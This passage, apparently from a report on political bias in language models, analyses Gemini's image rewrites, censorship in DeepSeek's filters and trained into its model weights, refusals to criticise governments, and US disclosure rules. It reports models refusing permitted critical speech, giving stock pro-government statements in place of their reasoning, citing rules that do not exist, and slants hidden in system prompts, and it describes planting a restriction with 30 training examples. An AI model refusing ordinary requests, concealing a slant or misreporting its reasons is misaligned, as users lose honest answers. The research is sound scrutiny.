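The measured bias depends on which population the pictures are compared with. If the population is all adults, and half of them are women, the rewrite removes the bias completely. But if it is surgeons in the user's country, and 30 percent of them are women, the share of women was 10 points too low in the original pictures and is 20 points too high in the new ones. Raghavan's argument was that Gemini's users come from all over the world. That is a reason to show a range of people, but it doesn't determine the right proportions.

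A request for a surgeon differs from a request for a Viking in its factual baseline. A picture of one imaginary surgeon can't get that surgeon's sex wrong, although a thousand such pictures can misrepresent the profession. Medieval popes, however, were all men. If the app applied the same rule to a request for a medieval pope, 37.5 percent of the popes would be women, and the rule would be correcting a skew that was accurate.

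Equal treatment requires the app to respond in the same way to requests that differ only in the group they name. Raghavan accepted this standard, writing that Gemini should draw "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as the user asked. A generator that draws one and refuses the other is biased by this standard, even if the refusals began as an attempt to avoid offence.

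An intervention that offsets a skew is therefore not automatically a bias that matters. It becomes one when it overcorrects, or when it changes answers that the facts or the user's own words have already determined. Gemini failed in the second way. Removing Google's tuning, as some critics wanted, would have brought back the original skew, which may be why Google turned off pictures of people altogether while it worked on a better version.

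The same test applies to Grok's instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased. xAI could describe it as a correction of skewed training data, since Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". But as with the popes, the instruction applied whether or not there was an error to correct. A report of a well-supported death toll, for instance, is not skewed merely because it appears in a newspaper.

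### DeepSeek's service and its downloadable model

People can use R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through the company's app, or they can download its parameters and run it on their own computers without DeepSeek's servers. If the company's restrictions on Chinese politics were only in the app, the downloaded copy would answer freely.

DeepSeek's app filters the model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how the service compares every question with a list of keywords. If a question matches, the service sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven safety standards, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the answer. Most of the standards deal with matters such as crime, privacy and abuse, but one, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with relevant local policies, laws and regulations. *Six misconceptions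 about large language models* (2026) reports that the app's filters interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan.

DeepSeek tested the same model with and without the filters on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. With the filters, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.2 to 8.5 percent, while the share of rejected questions rose about fivefold, from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. The test wasn't about Chinese politics, so these figures don't measure how many political answers the service removes.

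Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for restrictions in R1 itself. They drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and had another model write 30 questions on each. R1 restricted every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86. The behaviour persisted when people ran R1 privately, so it must be in the model's parameters.

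R1 usually restricted a question by giving a stock statement favourable to China rather than refusing to answer. Such statements made up 97.3 percent of its answers to a larger set of 10,030 questions that R1 restricted and three American models did not. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 produced a statement that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. It also skipped the step-by-step reasoning that it normally writes out first. Users may mistake a fluent official statement for the model's best attempt at the question, whereas they notice when an app deletes an answer.

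The restriction varies across DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3 gave a stock answer or refused on only 13.4 percent of the same 10,030 questions, though the comparison favors V3 because the researchers had chosen questions on which R1 failed. Still, six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gave such responses to at most 0.3 percent of the questions, so training on a restricted model's answers doesn't necessarily pass on the restriction.

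A developer can deliberately train a restriction into a model with only a few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 restricted answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, mostly for reasoning tasks, and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science changed little. The restriction also spread to some other Chinese topics that the added examples hadn't covered.

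DeepSeek's restrictions therefore operate in both the service and the model's parameters, which matters to anyone who builds on the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that a restriction in the service affects only that provider's users, while one in the parameters remains in every copy. The study tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. The Chinese models refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even for a peaceful event in support of the government.

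China's content rules give developers there a reason for such restrictions, but a developer's nationality alone doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight models from Chinese providers refused to answer purely financial questions in 18 of 23,736 attempts. One trigger was an annual report from Ralph Lauren, the American clothing company, which mentioned the effect of protests in Hong Kong on its business. Refusals could depend on how the tester reached the model, since going through an intermediary can hide the original provider's filter. A tester who records only the model's name may attribute a filter's behaviour to the model or miss the filter.

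### What ten models would not write

Outsiders can study DeepSeek's model separately from its service because they can run the model themselves. With most commercial models, they can only send requests and read the answers. The Oversight Board did this on a large scale in March 2026, with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The Board chose five restrictive jurisdictions, where governments enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It also chose five permissive ones, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each place the testers picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. They gave each model seven requests about each target, repeated each request five times, and collected 13,524 responses.

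Two of the requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34 percent of these requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

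The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models alone show that a gap isn't inevitable. The gap also didn't appear for every kind of request. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader, the models declined 41 percent of the time in both groups. They refused nearly all requests that involved violence, wherever the target was.

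The Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud with the extra filters off, so the filters in DeepSeek's own app can't have shaped the answers. All 60 of V3's opinions about the Chinese authorities favoured them, as did 84 percent of R1's 56.

The cause of the refusals is much less certain. The Board sent its requests from Australia and warns that models are applying restrictive speech laws in countries where the speech is legal. But the flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and it didn't include the user's location. A model could reasonably have answered as if the user were in Bangkok, where handing out a flyer against the king can lead to prison. When models advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive ones. Such explanations are unreliable,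 but they are at least as consistent with protecting the user as with deferring to a government.

Local law does not easily explain the refusals about Taiwan either. Taiwan's speech laws are permissive, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, compared with an average of 7.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The model may associate Taiwan with China, or it may have learned to refuse more requests about any subject that people call sensitive.

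The same refusals could have several causes. The training data may contain a lot of state media, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese-language data. Raters may have rewarded caution about dangerous places, or a company may have written a rule after a government complained. The Board suspects that the weaker differences come from training data and the more consistent ones from post-training, but it says it can't determine the cause. Writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor adds that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

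Outside testers can measure how differently a model treats two countries. By testing with the cloud provider's filters off, they can also rule out those filters as the source. More questions of the same kind wouldn't show where the remaining difference comes from, because tracing it takes access that outsiders lack. Google, for example, could send the flyer requests to versions of Gemini 3 Pro saved before and after each stage of training and see where the refusals begin.

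## What developers should disclose, and what disclosure can show

Suppose a resident of the city asks two chatbots, Alder and Birch, whether drivers should pay to enter the centre. Both give the same answer, four sentences in favour of the charge and half a sentence about its cost to drivers. Alder's answer favours the charge because 70 percent of the relevant passages in its training data do, and its developer gave it no instructions on the subject. Birch's training data was evenly divided, but its developer secretly added "Present the congestion charge favourably" to the system prompt.

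Most people would probably think worse of Birch's developer than of Alder's, and there are good reasons to. Birch's developer meant to influence the resident, and a company that slants one topic on purpose may be slanting others. It also hid the slant, so the resident couldn't allow for it as readers allow for a newspaper's known politics. It could end the slant immediately by deleting one line, whereas Alder's developer would have to retrain the model or write a counter-instruction that might have side effects.

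But the resident has read the same words in both cases and is just as likely to believe them. If Alder's developer found the lean in a March test and was still selling the model unchanged in June, it also chose to give residents a one-sided answer without telling them. A hidden instruction can also be better than none. If Alder's developer had secretly added "Give both sides equal space", the answer would have been fairer, even though the instruction would have been deliberate, concealed and easy to remove.

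These arguments support asking both developers for information, though not the same information. Birch's developer should publish the line, and Alder's, which has no such line, can publish how often its model favours the charge. A rule that covered only intentional slant would also reward ignorance, because a company that never tested its model could truthfully say it knew of no lean. A duty to disclose therefore does little about Alder unless its developer must also test the model.

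### What developers publish now

Developers could disclose something about every stage, and for each stage at least one organisation already does.

| Stage | What some organisations publish | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Olmo's full data and filters; other developers' summaries of their sources | The exact mixture, repeated pages and any measured lean |
| Post-training | Olmo's example answers and preference pairs | Commercial developers' instructions to raters, ratings and reward scores |
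| Intended behaviour | OpenAI's *Model Spec*; Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Internal policies that these documents leave out |
| System prompt | Anthropic's and xAI's prompts for their own chatbots | ChatGPT's full prompt and most operators' prompts |
| Blocking filters | Categories for Meta's and Alibaba's filters; DeepSeek's safety standards | Keyword lists and the reason for a particular block |
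| Bias tests | Anthropic's test prompts and scores; OpenAI's method and scores | Results that a company decides not to publish |
| Government requests | Counts of requests for users' data | Requests to change what a model says |

Birch's line would become public if its developer published prompts, as Anthropic does. It would stay hidden if the developer only described the effect of each change, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT in January 2026, or if an operator had added the line to a product built on someone else's model.

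Alder's lean comes from its training data, and two laws now require developers to publish some information about such data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the use of licensed data, user data and machine-generated data, and, for scraped text, the top 10 percent of web domains by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, and to explain whether and why they cleaned or modified the data.

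A list of domains might show that Alder's developer had scraped a site that campaigns for the charge. It wouldn't show that 70 percent of the passages favour the charge, or how often the developer had repeated its preferred pages, as Olmo's team did with high-scoring ones. Such a list is more useful to copyright holders checking whether a company used their work than to someone looking for political bias. California's question about cleaning is more relevant to bias, but a developer could probably answer it by writing that it had removed offensive and low-quality text. The makers of C4 could have given the same answer, and it wouldn't have told readers that their word list removed text in African American English at the highest rate.

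Many developers also publish a model card or system card, which describes how they trained and tested a model and what risks they found. These cards vary widely. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, gives examples in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes the training data in general terms as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, later added one that acknowledged political bias, and then published a card for Grok 4.1 that doesn't contain the word "bias".

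### An American rule against hidden judgments

American federal agencies now buy language models under a rule that distinguishes between Alder and Birch. The rule comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on accuracy, the order applies only to models the government buys, and it sets two principles for them.

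The first principle, "truth-seeking", means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that a model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

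Birch's developer breaks this rule because it encoded a judgment on purpose and hid it. The rule doesn't cover Alder's developer, which encoded nothing intentionally. An agency might still object that Alder isn't a neutral tool or that its answer gets the facts wrong, but the agency would have to rely on the more general wording of the two principles.

Birch's developer might be able to comply without changing the answer. Under the order, the White House budget office must let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, evaluations or similar documents. If Birch's developer published its line where users could easily find it, the judgment would arguably be "readily accessible". The order leaves open whether a page on the developer's website is enough or the resident has to see a notice beside the answer.

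The order also has a political slant. Trump's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in a model, and all three of the order's examples of bad behaviour are complaints from the right. A developer whose model summarises research on unconscious bias can't easily tell whether the summary counts as fact or dogma. When the budget office restated the principle for agencies, it left out the words "such as DEI".

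### What agencies must ask for, and what they may

That restatement is in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in December 2025 under the number M-26-04. It contains two lists. Agencies have to request four things from anyone who sells them a language model:

- an acceptable-use policy;
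- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

None of these has to include the system prompt, so Birch's developer could supply all four and keep its line secret. The prompt is on a longer, optional list for agencies that decide they need to know more. They may ask which kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias and with what results, and what a reseller changed in another company's model. They may also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. The answers would reveal a change made for the Chinese government and perhaps one for California's, but not one the White House had requested.

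Vendors give this information to the agency, not to the public. If a federal transport agency put Birch on its website and asked for the longer list, a contracting officer would learn about the line, but a resident who used the chatbot would not. OMB suggests that agencies may need more documentation for models that the public will use, but it doesn't tell them to publish it.

Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to national security systems, to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. OMB still encourages them to check the national security systems and open-source models. For image generators, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable". *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this flexibility notable because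 one of the order's complaints is about a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. It also points out that OMB doesn't ban any particular model. But a vendor that withholds required information could lose its contract or face a claim that it defrauded the government.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

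### How agencies applied the memo in 2026

In May the Department of Energy turned the memo into a contract clause, attached to an acquisition letter that shares the memo's title, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause defines neutrality more broadly than Trump's order does. By default, the system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint, whether or not anyone intended it. Alder would therefore fail along with Birch, at least if its lean extended beyond this one charge to a recognisable viewpoint.

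The contractor must test for such bias, including with paired prompts where feasible, and give the department a summary on request. It must repeat the tests every year unless the department sets another schedule. If asked, it must also describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. It must warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

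The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed its proposed requirements several times. Its March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their models followed the principles. The June draft required contractors to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, says the June draft also barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other means. The government would have used secret benchmarks to check compliance.

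Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of this draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the main complaints. The final version dropped most of that language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

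Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) also reports that contractors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people.

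The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave buyers templates for choosing which disclosures to require, requesting them from vendors and writing them into contracts. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two agencies could buy the same model and learn quite different things about it.

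### Vendors who grade themselves

Hickok welcomed the aims of OMB's memo but argued that vendors could satisfy it by assessing themselves. The bias scores an agency receives may come from the vendor's own tests, and the vendor benefits from a good result. It could get one without lying by choosing which results to submit. GPT-5.5, for instance, looked balanced on Anthropic's paired requests but heavily one-sided in the Washington Post's test.

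Hickok also criticised OMB for not setting a minimum level of detail for model cards, and for telling agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most of the large developers already had federal contracts by then. In September 2025, xAI had agreed to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so it could in principle sell the chatbot on the old terms until March 2027. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but the administration kept expanding its use.

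Another complaint is that users' reports of biased answers go to the vendor, which decides what to do about them. This is only partly fair, because OMB also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations. It doesn't require one for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

The later contract clauses address some of these criticisms. GSA reserved the right to run its own tests, and the Energy Department's letter mentions independent testing. But GSA doesn't have to test, and neither agency promises to publish its results. A government that tests in private could also punish a vendor for political reasons and claim that the reason was bias. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final GSA clause better balanced than the drafts, but told Will that it still leaves an official some room to try to coerce a vendor.

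### Asking about government pressure

Federal buyers can ask whether a foreign government has influenced a model, but ordinary users have no such right. The Oversight Board found that models refused more often to criticise governments that restrict speech. It recommended that AI companies disclose and explain to users how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at any stage from training to after release. It also asked companies to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to check whether their models have picked up restrictive speech norms by accident.

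When a refusal or an answer reflects a legal restriction, a company policy or official pressure, the Board wants the user to receive a notice that identifies the restriction and the country concerned. Businesses that build on the model would get standard documentation, such as system cards, because they may otherwise pass on a restriction unknowingly.

The recommendations draw on the Board's experience with social media. Google, Meta and X publish information about government requests to remove content, and in 2024 Meta acted on the Board's advice to tell users when such a request had led to a post's removal. But the removal of a post is a single event with a date and usually written records. A model may avoid criticising a king because of thousands of passages in its training data or the caution of its raters, without any official having requested it. Even an accurate register of requests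 would leave most such behaviour unexplained.

In 2026 the Board also sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had tried to obtain users' prompts or models' answers, to make a model produce or withhold particular information, or to make it promote or avoid particular opinions. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) describes the requests in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

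None of the agencies provided the information. South Africa's communications department sent no formal reply. Twelve agencies, including all six in Brazil, said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's science and technology department said answering would cost more than the legal limit, and didn't reply when the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal.

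Asare-Kyei presents the results as evidence of secrecy, which fits the last three replies better than the other twelve. An agency that had never contacted an AI company would also say it had no information, so the replies can't show whether these governments put pressure on developers. The choice of countries also limits the findings, because the Board needed places with workable information laws, and the governments that censor most heavily are less likely to have such laws.

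The companies are the other possible source. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for users' data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI has also published a policy for requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may inform the user unless the law forbids it. These reports would help a user who worries about surveillance, but they wouldn't show whether a ministry had asked a company to soften answers about its minister. If an official asked informally, the company might not count it as a request.

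### Checking a published rule against the product

If Birch's developer published a system prompt but left out the line about the charge, readers couldn't detect the omission from the published file. Something like this happened with Grok in July 2025, when the live prompt contained a line missing from xAI's public history. Even a complete and honest document describes only what the developer intended.

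Outsiders can sometimes detect the difference. If the developer also offers Birch's model to programmers, a tester can run it with the published prompt and compare its answers with the chatbot's. Suppose the chatbot favours the charge in 70 of 100 answers and the tester's copy does so in 50 of 100. If the two behaved identically, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 250 tests, so something undisclosed is probably influencing the chatbot. The tester still wouldn't know whether it was a hidden line in the prompt, a search tool or a newer version of the model.

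An auditor with access to the company's systems could read the live prompt and the record of changes to it, and confirm that the live prompt matches the public one. This could also protect trade secrets, since nothing else would have to be published. The audit would have to cover the whole record, not just the day of the visit, because a developer can change a prompt in minutes. GSA's seven-day notice can also come too late for such quick changes. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler were live for 16 hours, so a notice under that rule could have arrived almost a week after the problem was over.

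Disclosing test questions, unlike disclosing prompts, lets a developer train its model to pass the test, so auditors have good reason to keep some questions secret. But a secret test of something as vague as "unsolicited ideological content" would leave vendors guessing which answers the government wants. An auditor could avoid both problems by publishing the scoring rules and some sample questions in advance, and the remaining questions once it has finished using them.

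### Explaining a refusal

Users who want to know why a chatbot refused a request usually ask the chatbot, but models may cite policies that don't seem to exist. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 once refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it wrote every flyer requested against King Charles. Such explanations sound confident, but the model generates them like any other text, without looking up why it refused.

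A notice would be more reliable if it came from the software around the model. When a filter blocks an answer, the program can record which category matched, so the company knows the category for certain. The app can then display a notice such as "A filter stopped this answer under the category 'politically sensitive topics'." The company could show similar notices for a keyword list or a legal order that applies in the user's country.

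No such record exists for refusals that the model learned in training. The most a company could honestly write might be: "The model declined. We have no rule against this request." Even from this, users would learn that rewording the question might work, and researchers could check the statement against the company's published rules. The company would also have a reason to look into refusals it never intended.

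But notices can show people with bad intentions how to get round a filter, and a government that demands a restriction may also forbid the company to mention it. When a model gives a slanted answer instead of refusing, as DeepSeek's R1 usually did on restricted topics and as Birch does on the charge, a notice can appear only if the developer knows about the slant and is willing to label it.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

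A developer can publish its instructions to raters, but not a preference that the raters don't know they have. Raters may slightly favour one political side without noticing, even when their instructions are neutral. Publishing their party membership wouldn't show whether their ratings are biased, since a rater with any political views may judge fairly or unfairly.

The developer could give raters pairs of answers that are as similar in quality as possible but take opposite political sides, then publish how often the raters preferred each side. A result of 55 percent could easily be chance with 100 pairs, but would be hard to dismiss with 1,000. The developer could score the same pairs with its reward model, whose scores would also reflect leanings inherited from pretraining. People would disagree about which answers were equally good, so the developer should publish the pairs along with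 the result. Alder's developer could disclose its model's lean in the same way, by reporting what the model does even if the developer can't say exactly why.

### Documents that few people read

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more than 20,000 words long, and the *Model Spec* is also very long. A resident with a question about the congestion charge won't read either, and if they did, they would find general principles and nothing about the charge. Adding more documents could make an important change harder to notice.

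Still, a disclosure can protect people who never read it, as long as somebody else does. Ordinary users spotted Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, and journalists could measure the effect of later Grok prompts because xAI had published them. Missing versions and vague wording hinder such readers more than length does. A dated archive that marks every change would serve them better than a short, friendly summary.

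The resident needs something much shorter, shown alongside the answer. One line under Birch's reply, such as "The company that runs this chatbot has told it to support the charge", would help the resident more than the full prompt on another website. Alder's developer could write, "In tests, this model favoured the charge in 70 percent of its answers." If a chatbot showed a line like that for every subject, users would learn to ignore them, so the developer would have to decide which leanings were worth a warning, and that decision could also be slanted.

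## How much control users should have

A resident who learns that 70 percent of Alder's answers favour the congestion charge can switch to another chatbot or tell Alder to make the case against the charge. With more effort, she can run a model on her own computer and retrain it. These controls act on different stages of producing an answer, and the easiest ones mostly act on the last stages.

### What each control reaches

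| Control | What the user can change | What the user can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another model | Everything at once, by accepting another developer's data, training, prompt and filters | Any one of these separately |
| Custom instructions and personas | Part of the text the model reads before answering | Training data, post-training, the developer's and operator's instructions |
| Switching memory off | Whether notes on past conversations join that text | The same, plus other details the product supplies about the user |
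| Third-party filters ("middleware") | Which answers arrive, and in what form | How the model wrote them, and anything the provider has already blocked |
| Running a downloadable model | The system prompt and any separate blocking filters | Training data and post-training |
| Retraining a downloadable model | The model's parameters, through new examples | The developer's original choice of text |

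Custom instructions and personas (ready-made characters or styles) work like a system prompt with less authority. If the resident writes "Always include the case against the charge", she may stop seeing one-sided answers. But suppose Alder's developer used a quality filter that ranked newspaper prose above blogs, and the city's shopkeepers had mostly written about the charge on blogs. The model would still write her a speech against the charge, but without the shopkeepers' figures, because her instructions can't add what its training data left out. A web search may recover some of that material if it finds the blogs.

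Switching memory off doesn't make a user anonymous. Models can often still see the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

Middleware is software from an outside organisation that sits between a user and a service. The idea comes from social media, where a user might let a newspaper or a church rank their feed. For a chatbot, a local newspaper could offer a filter that checks each answer about the charge and adds any missing arguments. The resident would depend on the newspaper's judgment, and the newspaper's software would have to read her conversations.

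Downloadable models give users the most control. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise a model themselves. Running a model privately removes the provider's filters but leaves whatever the developer trained into it, as with DeepSeek's R1. Retraining can change that too. PoliTune shifted a model's political leanings by adjusting only a small fraction of its parameters. The resident could even train her model on the shopkeepers' blogs, if she could find them and had the skill.

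Choosing another model is much easier, but it may only replace one lean with another. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch story about a test by the research studio Convovo. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

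OpenAI objected that the test used its interface for programmers and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A forced choice also doesn't show how balanced a longer answer might be. Still, a user who switched from one of these models to the other for neutrality would not have found it in their verdicts. Switching would also have changed the user's sources without the user asking for that. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts from X in 41 percent.

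### The case for letting users decide

The argument for user control starts from the premise that reasonable people disagree about values. The nurse who drives to the night shift and a parent whose child has asthma, for example, might disagree about the charge. But this premise doesn't apply to the traffic figures. If traffic fell, a chatbot shouldn't say it rose just because the user dislikes the charge.

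The next premise is that no single default suits everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) supports this by criticizing ordinary preference training, which fits a model to the average rater and treats disagreement among raters as noise. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, doesn't distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. If half the raters strongly prefer a blunt verdict and half strongly prefer a neutral summary, the reward gap between the two answers is ln(50/50), or zero, the same as if none of them cared and they all chose at random.

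However, a default can be acceptable without being anyone's favourite. Stray proposes looking for answers that people on each side would accept to the same degree. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025) and found that they largely agreed with its *Model Spec*. People who agree with general principles may still disagree about particular answers, but the survey weakens the claim that any shared default must leave most people dissatisfied.

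The last premise is that a slant users choose isn't imposed on them. If the resident asks for the case against the charge, nobody manipulates her by providing it. This is the main moral difference between her instruction and the line Birch's developer hid in its system prompt. The premise holds only if she actually made the choice, and it covers only the effects on her.

### OpenAI's proposal and its current rules

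OpenAI made a version of this argument in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), three months after it launched ChatGPT. The company said it would improve the default behaviour and let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds". It also wanted public input on the defaults and the bounds. OpenAI argued that it would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power if it made all these decisions itself or built one system for everyone.

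The company accepted that customisation would mean answers that other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. It also saw two dangers in taking customisation too far. People could use the models maliciously, and "sycophantic AIs" could mindlessly amplify what their users already believed.

OpenAI's current rules put much of this into practice, since users can override the *Model Spec*'s default of objectivity by explicitly asking. OpenAI's notices for the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to that rule. Under the specification, models should also argue for almost any point on a spectrum of opinion when asked. In one of its examples, the model should argue that Stalin was a good leader while acknowledging the deaths his regime caused.

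One of the *Model Spec*'s public commitments seems to contradict this freedom. It says that customisation and personalisation should never override any principle that ranks above the guidelines on matters such as style, and objectivity ranks one level above them. If taken literally, the commitment would forbid changes that the rule on objectivity allows. The most sensible reading is that OpenAI's own tailoring must not quietly weaken objectivity, but users may still set it aside by asking directly. This would fit OpenAI's aim of keeping such changes visible.

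Users have less control in other companies' products because an operator's instructions outrank theirs. In one of the specification's examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins "No." OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It expects competition to discourage operators from imposing overly restrictive rules, but users can hardly leave a product over an instruction they don't know exists.

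ChatGPT's settings mostly affect how it communicates. Users can choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. They can also state political preferences in a free-text box, which OpenAI says accepts "any rules you want it to follow". But OpenAI offers no obvious setting for how much weight to give each side of a dispute. Such a setting would be closer to what the 2023 proposal seemed to promise.

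### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways to serve people with different values, and the city's debate shows how they differ. Suppose 45 percent of residents support the charge, 45 percent oppose it, and 10 percent want to charge only lorries.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. A developer could survey people, group their answers, and keep those with enough support. The model would mention the lorry proposal if the threshold were 5 percent, but not if it were 15 percent. To avoid false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has,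 though they note that models at the time did this badly.

Long answers tend to include several views, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. One earlier system went further by combining a general model with several trained on particular communities and having another model summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to give several views directly.

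A *steerable* model faithfully adopts the perspective a user requests. If the resident asks how a shopkeeper or a utilitarian would judge the charge, the answer should follow from that perspective. Personalisation is steering towards the user's own values. Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes, as they did when Neumann and colleagues told models that a user was a socialist or Black. Sorensen and colleagues judged in 2024 that the problem was far from solved.

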